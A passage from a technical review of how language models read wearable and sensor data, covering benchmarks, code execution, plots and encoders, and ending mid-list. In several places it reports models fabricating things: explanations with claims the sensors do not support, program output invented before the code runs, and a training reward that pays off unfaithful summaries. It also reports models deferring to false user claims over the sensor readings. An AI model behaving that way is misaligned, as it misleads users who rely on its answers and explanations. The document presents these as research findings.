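Suppose a model detects 90% of events and flags 5% of normal windows. In a benchmark where half the windows contain an event, 95% of its alarms are real. If only one window in 1,000 contains an event, the figure falls to 1.8%. A device that checked a new window every minute would raise about 72 false alarms a day.

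### Explanations that the data don't support

Users often see an explanation with an answer and may use it to judge whether the answer is right. The explanation helps them do this only if it describes the data correctly and tends to look weaker when the answer is wrong.

Li and colleagues trained their heartbeat model on explanations written by a larger general model. They used a program to compare every time, height and interval in the explanations with the recording, and it found no errors within a small tolerance. Human reviewers read 250 explanations for each dataset and judged 91.7% clear and accurate, 8.3% vague and none wrong. However, the larger model had received the correct heartbeats in its prompt. The checks therefore show that a model can justify a correct answer without misquoting the data, but they don't show how it would justify its own mistakes.

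The fine-tuned model had to produce both an answer and an explanation, and the explanation in its printed sample contains errors. The model gives the height of the true heartbeats as 2.915 to 3.200, but 6 of the 11 heights it had just listed fall outside that range, the lowest being 2.302. It also describes all other positive peaks as below 1.5, then rejects one with a height of 1.61. The list of heartbeats was correct, and the explanation could not have influenced it because the model writes the list first. A version that Li and colleagues trained without explanations found heartbeats equally well, with an F1 score of 0.948 compared with 0.947.

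In smart homes, explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, gave GPT-4o sensor states in words, such as "The stove is on", with start and end times. In one set-up, GPT-4o identified the activity and explained its choice. In the other, a specialized network identified the activity and selected the relevant sensor states, and GPT-4o only wrote the explanation.

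The specialized network once misclassified preparing a hot meal as taking medicine. The sensor states showed a person sitting in the living room with the television on. GPT-4o's explanation was that a television "often indicates a relaxed environment where someone might take their medicines". In another case, the network misclassified watching television as taking medicine. GPT-4o interpreted the recorded hand movements as possible handling of a medicine bottle or a pill, though no sensor had detected either. The prompt prohibited adding inferences that the data did not directly support.

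Fiori and colleagues did not count how often this happened. One explanation they print mentions six seconds of hand movements, but the prompt beside it lists only the stove and a person in the kitchen. The model may have invented the hand movements, or the researchers may have paired the explanation with the wrong prompt.

In two surveys with 247 participants in total, people rated GPT-4o's explanations of the network's choices higher than explanations that simple rules generated from the same sensor states. The surveys included only correct predictions, so they don't show whether readers would notice a mistake. When GPT-4o identified the activity itself, its wrong answers came with shorter explanations, which the researchers judged less convincing.

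GPT-4o also read too much into weak evidence when identifying a person's activity. In a home with mostly motion sensors, a six-minute window included movement near a desk, a piano, an armchair, the fridge and the stove. The person was working, but GPT-4o took the movement near the stove as a sign of cooking and answered "Kitchen Activity", even though a motion sensor there responds to anyone who walks past.

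Some of these errors occur because the two main datasets have no label for the moments between activities, so the system has to name an activity even when somebody is only walking from one room to another. This forced choice resembles the number-series prompt that didn't mention randomness, and an option such as "none of these" might help in the same way. Fiori and colleagues suggest removing such moments from the data and having a second model check each claim in an explanation against the sensor states.

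### When a user contradicts the sensors

A user's statement in the prompt can also completely outweigh the sensor readings. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) constructed 252 conflicts between sensor data and a user's claim, such as sensors indicating walking while the user claims to be sitting. Each question had four possible answers, and the sensors were always right. In the main test, four open-weight models with 4 to 35 billion parameters answered with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning or run code.

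The activity data consisted of 14 statistics with technical names, such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801", rather than a stream of readings. The smart-home data were event logs that included room names. The health data had plain labels and compared readings with a personal baseline, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a usual 65.

| Answers that followed | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B | Qwen3-35B |
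|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity: user | 100% | 90% | 100% | 99% |
| Activity: sensors | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Smart home: user | 90% | 83% | 92% | 63% |
| Smart home: sensors | 10% | 10% | 8% | 38% |
| Health: user | 15% | 12% | 0% | 10% |
| Health: sensors | 55% | 5% | 25% | 52% |
| Health: neither | 30% | 83% | 75% | 38% |

The four models gave 576 answers to the 144 activity conflicts, of which 561 followed the user and 2 followed the sensors. The paper's text gives the share that followed the user as 88.8% to 100%, depending on the model and dataset. The 88.8% appears to be a mistake, because the lowest share in the paper's results is 90.0%, and 88.8 is the gap in percentage points between following the user and following the sensors.

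The version of Llama in the test had no training on human feedback, yet it still followed the user in 90% of the activity cases. Such training can encourage a tendency to agree with users, but that tendency is not enough to explain this behavior.

Deference to the user almost vanished on the clearly labelled health data, so Zhang, Qin and Chen argue that the format is mainly responsible for it. The models still didn't read the health data well. Only 34% of their answers were right, where random guessing would score 25%, and over half matched neither the sensors nor the user. GLM-4-9B never followed the user on these questions but did no better than chance.

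They trace the problem inside the models with a measure called the context integration ratio. Just before a model answers, its internal state is a vector with thousands of components. Adding sensor data to the prompt changes this vector, but only changes in a few directions affect the scores of the four answers:

```
context integration ratio =
    length of the part of the change that affects the answer scores
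    / length of the whole change
```

The ratio ranges from 0, when the data change the model's internal state without affecting its answers, to 1, when the whole change affects them. A random change to a vector of 4,096 components would give a ratio of about 0.03. On the activity questions, the ratio was 0.03 to 0.08 for sensor data and 0.07 to 0.17 for the user's claim.

Zhang, Qin and Chen conclude that numerical sensor data barely affect the decision. Llama's results fit this conclusion, since its ratio for sensor data was no higher than for a random change. For the other three models, the ratio was 1.4 to 2.4 times the random level for vectors of their size. The ratio also doesn't measure how large the change is or whether it favours the right answer. A change of length 100 with a ratio of 0.05 moves the answer scores more than a change of length 20 with a ratio of 0.15. On the health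 questions, Qwen3-4B had a lower ratio for the sensor data than for the user's claim, yet it followed the sensor data more than three times as often as the claim.

### Whether the models could read the sensor data

Deferring to the user is less surprising if a model can't interpret the sensor data. When given the data without a claim from the user, the two models with published figures, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, had an accuracy between 28.6% and 40.5% across all 252 cases, compared with 25% for chance.

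The paper does not split these figures by type of data, but the activity results were probably worse than the average. Qwen3-4B got 55% of the health questions right even with a false claim in the prompt. If it did at least as well without the claim, it got at most 36% of the other questions right.

If a model can identify an activity from the numbers 40% of the time and the user is right 80% of the time, following the user is reasonable unless the prompt gives the sensors priority. The high rate of deference is therefore weak evidence that models understand sensor data but disregard them. It is still a warning to designers, because a system that relied on these statistics to catch false claims would have caught almost none.

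In one of two experiments that directly altered the models' internal vectors, the researchers pushed the vector in a direction they had calculated to favour the right answer over the user's. This corrected 80.2% of 802 wrong answers, while random pushes of the same size corrected none. Because the calculation used the right answer, the result shows that the researchers could steer the model but doesn't show that the model had understood the sensor data.

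In the other, more informative experiment, the researchers removed the part of the vector through which the user's claim affected the answer. If the models had understood the readings, they should then have answered correctly, but accuracy on the activity questions rose only to between 5% and 30%.

The proposed repair, geometric authority calibration, has the same weakness. It blends the model's internal state with the state produced by the question alone, without sensor data or the user's claim. Accuracy on the activity conflicts rose from between 0% and 1.6% to between 21.9% and 27.5%. Because the user is always wrong in this test, a model that simply guessed would get about 25%, so the repair did no better than guessing. When the model was given only sensor data, with no conflicting claim, the repair lowered accuracy to between 23.0% and 29.0%. The method seems to suppress the readings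 along with the user's claim.

Asking the models to reason step by step gave 4% to 13% on the activity conflicts, and describing the readings in words gave 5% to 15%. Zhang, Qin and Chen present their repair as a proof of concept and did not test frontier models, which may read such statistics much better.

### Testing whether the readings matter

Changing the readings and keeping everything else in the prompt the same reveals whether a model uses them. Each change has a different expected result:

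| Change | What a grounded model should do |
|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt unchanged | Give the same answer, apart from ordinary randomness |
| Remove the readings | Decline to answer, or do no better than the remaining text allows |
| Replace them with another recording | Give the answer that fits the new recording |
| Shuffle them in time | Keep its answer about the average, but not about rhythm or sequence |

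Replacement is the most useful of these. In a test with 100 recordings, 80 of walking and 20 of sitting, a model that answers "walking" every time scores 80%. If the tester replaces every recording with one of the other activity, the model's answers stay the same and its score drops to 20%. A model that identifies each activity correctly 90% of the time would still score 90% after the replacement, and about 82% of its answers would change.

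To allow for randomness, the tester can subtract the changes that occur anyway:

```
effect of the readings = share of answers that change after replacement
                       − share that change when the prompt is repeated
```

When a test swaps one recording for another, the correct answer should change, because replacing one walk with another shows little about whether the model uses the readings. If the other text in the prompt mentions that the person has just been running, a recording of sleep contradicts it, and the test then measures which source the model follows.

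Removing the readings is simpler, but a model may refuse to answer or respond to the obvious gap in the prompt. Removal is mainly useful as a baseline for accuracy. On *SensorQA*, for example, a model with no sensor data did almost as well as the best model with charts. Zhang, Qin and Chen also tested removal, running every case with the question alone, with only the sensor data, with only the user's claim, and with both.

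Shuffling a sequence shows whether a model uses its order. The vision models that did badly on shuffled hand gestures relied on the order, not just the range of values. If shuffling doesn't change a language model's answer about walking rhythm, the answer probably came from the overall level of movement or from other text in the prompt.

Partial replacement tests on models of late 2026 gave mixed results. Attaching a table's column names to the wrong values changed far more of GPT-6 Luna's decisions than repeating the request did, but it changed fewer of Qwen3.8-27B's decisions than harmless shuffling did. Gemini 3.8 Flash relied too heavily on lists of objects in a room, often following wrong coordinates over the video.

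A model may use some channels and ignore others, so it makes sense to replace the data in one channel at a time and check whether the answer changes. For 100 recordings with heart rate, acceleration and skin temperature, this takes 300 extra requests, plus 100 repeats with the original data to measure how much answers vary by chance. If replacing the heart rate never changes an answer about physical exertion, the model is not using that channel, even if its explanations often mention it.

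## Letting the model compute with code

With code execution, the readings stay in a file or database instead of entering the prompt. The model receives only the question and a description of the data, such as the file name, the columns and their units. It can write several programs or database queries, reading each result before writing the next one or answering.

### One minute of wristband data

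Suppose somebody wants to know for how long the wearer's total acceleration exceeded 1.5 g in a one-minute recording. The model might write this Python program:

```
import pandas as pd
d = pd.read_csv("wrist.csv")              # columns t, x, y, z
total = (d.x**2 + d.y**2 + d.z**2) ** 0.5
print("rows:", len(d))
print("seconds above 1.5 g:", (total > 1.5).sum() / 100)
```

The output might be:

```
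rows: 6000
seconds above 1.5 g: 4.37
```

If the readings are in a database, a single query does the same job (2.25 is the square of 1.5):

```
SELECT COUNT(*) / 100.0 FROM wrist WHERE x*x + y*y + z*z > 2.25
```

The program and its output take fewer than 200 tokens, whereas the readings would take 90,000. The program also compares and counts exactly, so split digits, missed carries and lost positions no longer matter. It selects columns by name, so their order makes no difference, and it works just as well on an hour of data as on a minute. The gain can be large, as it was when GPT-5.5 had to locate events in long recordings.

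Code doesn't correct a wrong assumption. If the file is in metres per second squared, gravity alone is 9.8, so nearly every reading exceeds 1.5 and the program prints about 60 seconds. If the device really sampled at 94 Hz, the 437 readings above the threshold span 4.65 seconds, not 4.37. A program that used only the z axis would run without an error message but compute a different quantity. Code also can't restore decimals that somebody rounded away before saving the file.

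### Results on health signals

*HEARTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, all released by early 2026, that analysed health data by writing Python. Its 110 tasks and 20,226 test cases came from 16 datasets, with signals ranging from wrist acceleration and blood glucose to brain waves and coughs. The models could use only basic software packages, so that the test would measure their reasoning rather than their access to advanced tools.

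All scores run from 0 to 1. The baseline in this table guesses at random or predicts an average, except in the first two rows:

| Task | Baseline | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate a statistic | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Extract a feature | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Locate an event | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Classify a physiological state | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Infer something about the person | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
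| Fill a gap in a signal | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Forecast a signal | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Derive one signal from another | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Put signals in time order | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Compare visits months or years apart | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Overall | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The baseline's overall score is misleadingly close to that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest. Li and colleagues gave the baseline a perfect score by definition on the first two kinds of task, which have exact solutions and make up one of the four categories they averaged. Without that category, the baseline falls to about 0.48, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scores between 0.61 and 0.65. Llama 4 Maverick scores below the baseline overall, at 0.58, but above it without that category, at about 0.53.

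The baseline also affects the paper's finding that general ability hardly predicts these scores. Before looking for a correlation, Li and colleagues excluded as outliers the two models that scored below 0.61, both of which were among the four with the lowest general scores. Based on the published figures, the correlation is about 0.3 without these two models and 0.5 with them. Neither correlation includes the two best models on the benchmark, because they had no general score.

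Code worked well when the question defined a calculation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.95 on counting steps in two minutes of walking and told daytime from night-time wrist recordings 94% of the time. But given 150 seconds of wrist data and 14 possible activities, it chose the right one only 13% of the time. The best model was right 17% of the time, and guessing would give 7%. Accuracy was low partly because the list of activities includes both "vehicle" and "transportation", and both "activity" and "mixed-activity".

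The scores for filling gaps deserve less weight. When 30 seconds were missing from a heart recording, a flat line at the signal's average scored 0.93, higher than all 16 models. A flat line contains no heartbeats, so this measure can penalize a realistic reconstruction whose beats are slightly mistimed.

Li and colleagues also collected published results from specialized models for 32 of the classification, location and comparison tasks. These models average 0.84, compared with 0.46 for the average language model and 0.54 for the best language model on each task. They lead on 30 of the 32 tasks. The comparison appears to leave out the two newest language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5. It lists 0.25 as the best score for finding when an activity starts and ends, although Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.79 on it. Including both models raises the average of the best scores only to 0.57.

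The size of that gap is uncertain because the specialized models' results come from other studies, which often used different data or scoring. Even so, those differences alone can't easily explain a gap of almost 0.3 across so many tasks.

A smaller comparison shows more directly what code contributes. Four models did 20 tasks twice, first by direct reading and then with code:

| Direct reading → code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | GLM 4.7 |
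|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.91 → 0.84 | 0.77 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.88 | 0.70 → 0.90 |
| Classification and location | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.35 → 0.37 | 0.33 → 0.37 | 0.37 → 0.41 |
| Gaps and forecasts | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.63 → 0.59 | 0.72 → 0.65 |
| Order and comparison | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.49 → 0.52 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.63 → 0.54 |

Three of the four models calculated much better with code, but code hardly changed their ability to recognize what a signal meant. The test probably understates the benefit, because it used only recordings short enough to fit in a prompt. Between 40% and 60% of the benchmark's tasks were too long for direct reading.

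### Questions to a database

Factories and vehicle fleets often store readings in time-series databases, which have their own commands for time windows and missing values. *TSSDA* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2027; first published November 2026) introduces TERN, a test built from 32 industrial databases, with 13,182 questions that each have a correct query. The average database has 92 devices and 2,313 measured quantities, so even finding the right column can be difficult.

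GPT-6.1 Sol did best among the models without special training:

| Questions | Queries that ran | Queries with the right result | Wrong results among queries that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92% | 69% | 26% |
| Standard | 80% | 46% | 42% |
| Analytical | 60% | 31% | 48% |
| All | 78% | 49% | 37% |

The last column is the most worrying. A model that could read error messages and try again would probably repair many of the failed queries, but it would get no error message for the 29% of all queries that ran and returned the wrong data.

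In one printed example, GPT-6.1 Sol left out a unit conversion that the database description implied. In another, it was asked to skip three series and return the next three, but it listed the series by device instead of by measured quantity, so the query returned the wrong ones.

Fine-tuning on the query language raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, from 5% with only examples in the prompt to 50%, about the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. An AI agent wrote the questions and reference queries, and Zheng and colleagues then checked them with a language model and by hand. A few answers may still have been marked wrong because of faulty references.

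### Agents for personal health data

*Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (2024) introduced 4,000 questions with exact answers and PHIA, an agent that writes and runs code on fitness-tracker records. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes a system in which one agent calculates results, such as whether a user's running speed has changed, and another interprets them using medical knowledge.

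A system can offer the model a fixed set of tested functions instead of letting it write its own programs. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested this approach in November 2026 with nine models and 100 questions about ten artificial people. Each person had 45 days of daily values, such as steps, sleep and resting heart rate. The models read the whole record in the prompt, fetched the daily values they needed and did the calculations themselves, or sent the question to a second language model, which chose one of eight functions. Ordinary code then returned a short result with warnings about missing data.

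| Correct answers | Record in the prompt | Values fetched | Tested functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 44% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| All nine models | 83% | 82% | 97% |

The average gain of 14 points over reading the record overstates the effect. Some models, including Gemini 4 Neon, ran out of output tokens while working through the record, and one question about trends had a reference answer that matched the rule the functions use. Without these cases, the gain is 7 points. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of computing in code, because the weaker models had help from a second model and the warnings.

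The strongest models of late 2026 made few mistakes even when they read the record directly. This supports direct reading only for short summaries, because a table of 45 daily values is far easier to read than a minute of raw acceleration.

On PHIA's questions, the tested functions gave correct answers 50% of the time, compared with 56% for direct reading. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy fell from 65% with direct reading to 45% with the functions. The errors came from limits on the information the model received, not from arithmetic. To protect privacy, the system released as little information as possible, so when a question asked on how many days something happened, the model often received only a yes or no. Some questions about heart rate failed because the user's permission covered only resting heart rate.

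Measured accuracy also depended on how "the last 7 days" was defined, because PHIA's reference answers for that phrase cover eight days. When the researchers wrote the function calls by hand, the results matched 94.7% of the reference answers with the eight-day definition and 78.1% with the ordinary seven-day one.

### Errors that survive

Models rarely seem to leave a tool unused when it is their only way to reach the data. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, models made at least one request in all 900 runs that required them to fetch values. But in 74 runs, a model wrote a request as ordinary text instead of in the required format. The test software ran these requests anyway, but a stricter system would have ignored them.

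A model can also invent a program's output before the program runs. In a sample run from *HEARTS*, a model wrote a program to load wrist data, then made up an output of 6,000 readings with hardly any movement, which it interpreted as sleep. The real output showed 14,800 readings with peaks above 5 g, and the model changed its answer to walking. Software can prevent this by pausing the model as soon as it finishes writing a program, until the real output arrives.

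Models usually copy a short result correctly, though in the long-addition test Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally miscopied its program's output. Errors are more likely when a program prints a long list, because the model must again read the values itself. When asked whether someone had slept less than six hours on any night, in four runs the model received a list of sleep durations that were all longer than six hours and still answered "yes". The program should print the answer itself, or at least the shortest duration.

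Choosing the wrong analysis is probably the most common remaining error, and it accounts for much of the difficulty with databases. One artificial person's phone recorded some of the same steps as their watch. gpt-oss-120b added the two counts and reported 11,405 steps instead of 7,409. It did this without code, but a program that added every row would make the same mistake even though its arithmetic was correct.

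Extra data can reduce accuracy. All 16 models in *HEARTS* filled gaps in glucose readings less accurately when they also received the calories burned during activity. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.99 to 0.74, although it could have ignored the extra column.

Finally, a model may misread a correct result. When the nine models used tested functions, only 29 of 900 answers were wrong, and in 28 of those cases the model had received a result from the functions. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, reported a total of 29,680 steps even though the result came with a note that it covered only four of seven days, so the true figure was unknown.

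Another sample run from *HEARTS* combines several of these errors. The model's program estimated steps by counting how often the acceleration crossed its average, which gave 261 steps per minute, an implausible rate for walking. The same output showed a pattern that repeated every 0.54 seconds, or 111 times per minute, but the model didn't comment on the conflict. The program also returned "walking" whether or not the readings met its conditions for walking, so the answer didn't depend on the data even though the model had run code.

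### Checks on the data and the answer

A few lines of code can test the assumptions in the wristband example. In Python, `assert` stops the program when a condition is false:

```
gap = d.t.diff().max()
rate = (len(d) - 1) / (d.t.iloc[-1] - d.t.iloc[0])
assert 0.5 < total.median() < 2     # g, not metres per second squared
assert 99 < rate < 101              # readings per second
assert gap < 0.05                   # no missing stretch
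```

These lines would catch the wrong unit and the 94 Hz recording, if the timestamps are correct. A similar limit on step rates would reject 261 steps per minute. It also helps to calculate an important result by two methods and stop if they disagree, as the two step rates did. Kodathala and colleagues check every imported value against a plausible range, but they did not measure how many errors this prevents.

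A program can also compare every number in the model's answer with the program's output. This check would have caught gpt-oss-20b's claim that a user had slept "about 5 hours", because the output contained no sleep figure. But it would have passed the total of 29,680 steps, which was in the output. To prevent that mistake, the program has to withhold the total when days are missing.

Some systems do more than check numbers. WEQA, for example, compares the evidence for an answer with outside knowledge, according to *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026).

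Warnings about missing data had mixed effects on abstention, which means declining to answer when the data are insufficient. Five of the 100 questions about artificial people had no reliable answer, so the correct response was "unknown". The nine models gave this response in 31 of 45 runs when they read the data directly, and in 41 when they used the tested functions with their warnings. However, they also wrongly answered "unknown" to answerable questions slightly more often, in 1.5% of runs, up from 0.3%.

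The effect reversed on real Fitbit data, where six open-weight models correctly answered "unknown" in 12 of 48 runs when they read the record but in only 3 when they used the functions. A warning in the text is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

Letting ordinary code handle dates had a clearer benefit. *Bloom* (2025), a health-coaching system, accepts phrases such as "last week" in its data requests because the language models could not reliably calculate dates. Kodathala and colleagues found the same weakness when models compared one week's steps with the previous week's. After they put the start and end dates in the prompt, correct answers rose from 73 to 88 out of 90. They had seen the models' earlier mistakes on this question, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

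Fixed functions are easier to test than a new program that a model writes each time, and they can make answers more consistent. On 20 repeated questions about sleep, the six open-weight models were right in all five attempts 88% of the time with tested functions and 70% of the time when they read the record. But fixed functions limit what a user can ask. More than half of PHIA's questions need something that the eight functions don't offer, such as a median or a standard deviation.

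### When code is impractical

Calling a tool can slow a model down or speed it up. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 6.5 seconds to answer with the tested functions and 3.0 seconds when it read the record directly. Gemma 4 26B took 10.8 seconds with the functions instead of 27.7 because it no longer had to work through the whole record. The effect on cost also varied by model. Each correct answer from Claude Fable 5.2 cost 3 cents with the functions and 8 cents without them, while direct reading was slightly cheaper for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Bloom* avoids one delay by not forcing the model to decide before every reply whether it needs health data, a step that caused many unnecessary requests in an earlier system.

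A wait of several seconds is acceptable for a question about last month's sleep but not for detecting a fall. In 6.5 seconds, the wristband takes 650 more readings on each axis. A fixed program on the device can check each reading as it arrives, and a language model can describe the event afterwards.

A system can work offline if it has enough hardware. *HiMe* (2026) is an open-source platform that runs a health agent on the user's own computer, and *Bloom* queries health data on the phone itself. A small wearable has much less memory, and *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) notes that the computing and memory demands of language models limit their practical use. Such a device can run a program written and tested in advance, but it usually can't run a model that writes new ones.

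Security concerns can also rule out code. A model's program needs access to the data, and a faulty one could delete or expose them. A read-only copy in an isolated environment reduces that risk, but not every hospital or factory can provide one. Some questions, such as which of 14 activities a recording shows, have no simple formula for a model to program, and a trained encoder may be more useful for those.

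## Replacing digits with words, plots or learned encoders

For questions that no short program can answer, such as which swimming stroke a recording shows, a system can change what the model receives. It can describe the readings in words or symbols, draw them as a plot, or pass them through an encoder. For one minute of data from the three-axis wristband (18,000 readings), the options compare as follows:

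| Input | Size | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90,000 tokens | Every printed value | Decimals beyond the rounding |
| Summary in words | About 100 tokens | Whatever the summary mentions | Everything else |
| One letter per reading | Up to 18,000 tokens | Rough level and order | Differences within a step |
| Plot of 512 × 512 pixels | 255 tokens in GPT-4o | Overall shape, highs and lows | Exact values, fine timing |
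| Encoder, 8 readings per vector | 2,250 vectors | Whatever training made useful | Possibly anything else |

### Letters and verbal summaries

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *From Numbers to Prompts*, divide the range of a series into five equal steps and write each reading as a letter from A (lowest) to E. For the 20 readings from a wrist that starts and stops moving, each step is 0.11 g wide:

```
0.94 0.95 0.94 0.95 0.94 1.32 1.05 0.81 0.88 1.02  →  BBBBBECAAC
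1.35 1.06 0.80 0.87 1.01 1.33 1.04 0.94 0.95 0.94  →  ECAABECBBB
```

The three peaks and their spacing are still visible, but 1.01 and 1.02 get different letters, while 0.94 and 1.01 get the same one. The steps also depend on the highest and lowest readings, so a single faulty reading of 8 g would widen each step to 1.44 g, and all 20 of these readings would become A.

With such letters in the prompt, four small language models forecast with up to 69% less error. The gain didn't always depend on the letters themselves. When Yoon and Kim varied the number of letters from three to ten, Phi-3.5-mini's predictions didn't change. They take this as a sign of a stable internal representation, but a simpler explanation is that the model ignored the letters.

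A summary in words can discard far more. In *TimeSRL*, a language model reads 14 days of daily values, such as sleep, phone use and time at home, and describes them in plain language. It then predicts an anxiety or depression score from 0 to 6 using only that description. These are the average errors for anxiety in one dataset, on groups of people the trained model had not seen:

| Model | Predicting from the data | Predicting from its own summary |
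|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.37 | 1.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.19 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 1.34 | 1.24 |

Without training, the summaries made both models worse. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a student slept only 2.3 hours one night. GPT-5's summary focused on the worst days and led to a score of 4. The trained model's summary also included the days when sleep and activity recovered, and it led to the correct score of 1.

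During training, the model wrote eight summaries for each case and made a prediction from each. The reward depended only on the error of the prediction:

```
reward = exp( −error² / 2.88 )
```

An exact prediction earns a reward of 1, a miss by one point 0.71, and a miss by two points 0.25. A summary that contains a false statement can therefore earn the full reward if the predicted score is correct. Fan and colleagues warn that a readable summary may not be faithful to the data.

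The advantage over conventional methods was small. The best conventional method had an average error of 1.28, and linear regression had 1.35. The comparison didn't include a baseline that gave everyone the same score, so it's hard to tell how much the sensor data contributed to any of these predictions.

### Drawing the readings as a plot

A plotting program places each reading by time on the horizontal axis and by value on the vertical axis, then joins the points. A model that accepts images splits the plot into patches, converts them into vectors, and processes these along with the words of the question.

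In an image 512 pixels wide, each column of pixels covers about 12 of the wristband's 6,000 samples. The line shows the highest and lowest of the 12, but not their order. If the vertical axis runs from −2 to 2 g, one pixel covers 0.008 g, so a vibration between 0.937 and 0.943 g would be invisible unless the program zoomed in.

In *By My Eyes*, Yoon, Tolera and colleagues (2024) proposed using plots instead of digits after finding that GPT-4o had trouble with long lists of digits. They generated sine and sawtooth waves of different lengths and asked the model for the mean and the type of wave, with one worked example and 30 repetitions of each task. The error on the mean grew steadily with length. Accuracy on the wave type fell sharply beyond 100 values and was close to chance at 500.

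They then compared text and plots on nine sensing tasks. They gave GPT-4o one labelled example of each class, and it could not run code. The specialized models were networks trained on most of each dataset.

| Task | Text | Plot | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday activities | 66% | 67% | 95% |
| Arm movements | 10% | 43% | 95% |
| Swimming styles | 51% | 73% | 99% |
| Heart recordings, condition 1 | 73% | 80% | 88% |
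| Heart recordings, condition 2 | 62% | 68% | 86% |
| Heart recordings, condition 3 | 47% | 55% | 90% |
| Heart recordings, condition 4 | 53% | 57% | 90% |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals | 27% | 30% | 64% |
| Stress from breathing | 48% | 61% | 69% |
| Average | 49% | 59% | 86% |

Plots outperformed text on every task and used 15.8 times fewer tokens on average (1,979 instead of 31,244). But arm movements alone account for a third of the total gain, and several of the other differences are small. The token counts for the heart tasks are consistent with three images per prompt, which suggests one example for each of two classes, plus the recording to classify. If so, guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4o was barely better than chance on the last two conditions even with plots. With 30 recordings per class, a difference of four points could easily be luck.

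With a 27-point lead, the specialized models were a much better option in 2024 for a developer with enough labelled recordings. They had far more training data, though, so the gap doesn't mean that plots are a poor input.

The type of plot mattered as much as the choice between plots and text. When GPT-4o chose a chart from a written description of the task, it picked spectrograms for the accelerometer data. Spectrograms show the strength of each frequency over time and are often used for vibration and sound. Accuracy on swimming styles was 20% with spectrograms, compared with 74% with an ordinary line plot. For one heart condition, accuracy was 80% with a plot that separated the individual heartbeats and 60% with the plain waveform. Yoon and colleagues got the best or nearly the best result on each task by drawing several charts and letting GPT-4o choose after seeing them.

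They also found that plots become hard to read with many channels. A dense brain-wave cap can have 256, too many for one set of axes, and giving each channel its own small plot lowered accuracy in their tests. They recommend text for questions about exact values.

### Text against plots in newer models

Results from 2026 are more mixed. *KairosVL* (2026) reports that commercial models did better with plots than with text in every scenario tested. An image of 5,400 × 1,800 pixels used only about 1,500 tokens. When the models received text, they often copied long stretches of data into their reasoning, sometimes until they reached the limit on response length.

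Astronomy provides a useful counterexample, because it has both smooth curves and unevenly timed measurements. *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (2026) gave three frontier models the same data as plots and as tables of numbers:

| Accuracy | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness by wavelength, plot | 57.7% | 38.1% | 35.1% |
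| Brightness by wavelength, table | 51.8% | 57.7% | 25.6% |
| Measurements over time, plot | 61.3% | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| Measurements over time, table | 74.6% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| Measurements over time, shuffled table | 68.3% | 41.6% | 40.1% |

For measurements over time, all three models did much better with tables than with plots. The paper attributes this to the timing of the observations, which can make a plot ambiguous. About half of the tables' advantage remained after shuffling, so the models also benefited from the values themselves. Wearable data often has gaps and uneven sampling too, so a table with timestamps may be safer than a plot.

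Giving a model both a plot and the digits helps in some cases and hurts in others. In *Twice Upon a Time* (2026), GPT-5 scored 52.4% with plots and 55.6% with plots and text on a benchmark of 15 time-series tasks. *TSRouter* (2026) describes a question about a curve that begins with exponential growth. Three models given only the digits labeled that stretch linear, probably because its first increases were so small. Three models given the plot answered correctly, but two of them answered wrongly when also given the digits. This is a single question, chosen to illustrate a system that picks the input form for each query.

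A model given both a plot and the numbers may make little use of the plot. In *CaTS-Bench*, removing the plot made little difference to models' descriptions as long as they still had the numbers. Printing the values on the plot helped much more than the curve did, especially with maximum, minimum and mean values.

A second image can add information if it shows the data differently. *Twice Upon a Time* trained a model that takes each series as both a line plot and a delay map, which usually plots each value against an earlier one. It scored 53.2% overall, versus 44.8% for a version given the same line plot twice. The extra image didn't help with perceiving the data, where a line plot alone already scored 87.4%.

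### How an encoder feeds a language model

Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2025), in *LENS*, built an encoder for four-hour recordings from phones and watches. It processes each channel separately:

1. It subtracts the channel's mean from every reading and divides by the standard deviation. Both figures go into the prompt as text, so that the model can still tell a resting heart rate from a racing one.
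2. It cuts the channel into patches of eight readings.
3. It adds a 16-number code for position to each reading, so a patch contains 8 × 17 = 136 numbers.
4. A small network converts the patch into one vector of 5,120 numbers, the same size as the vector for a token.

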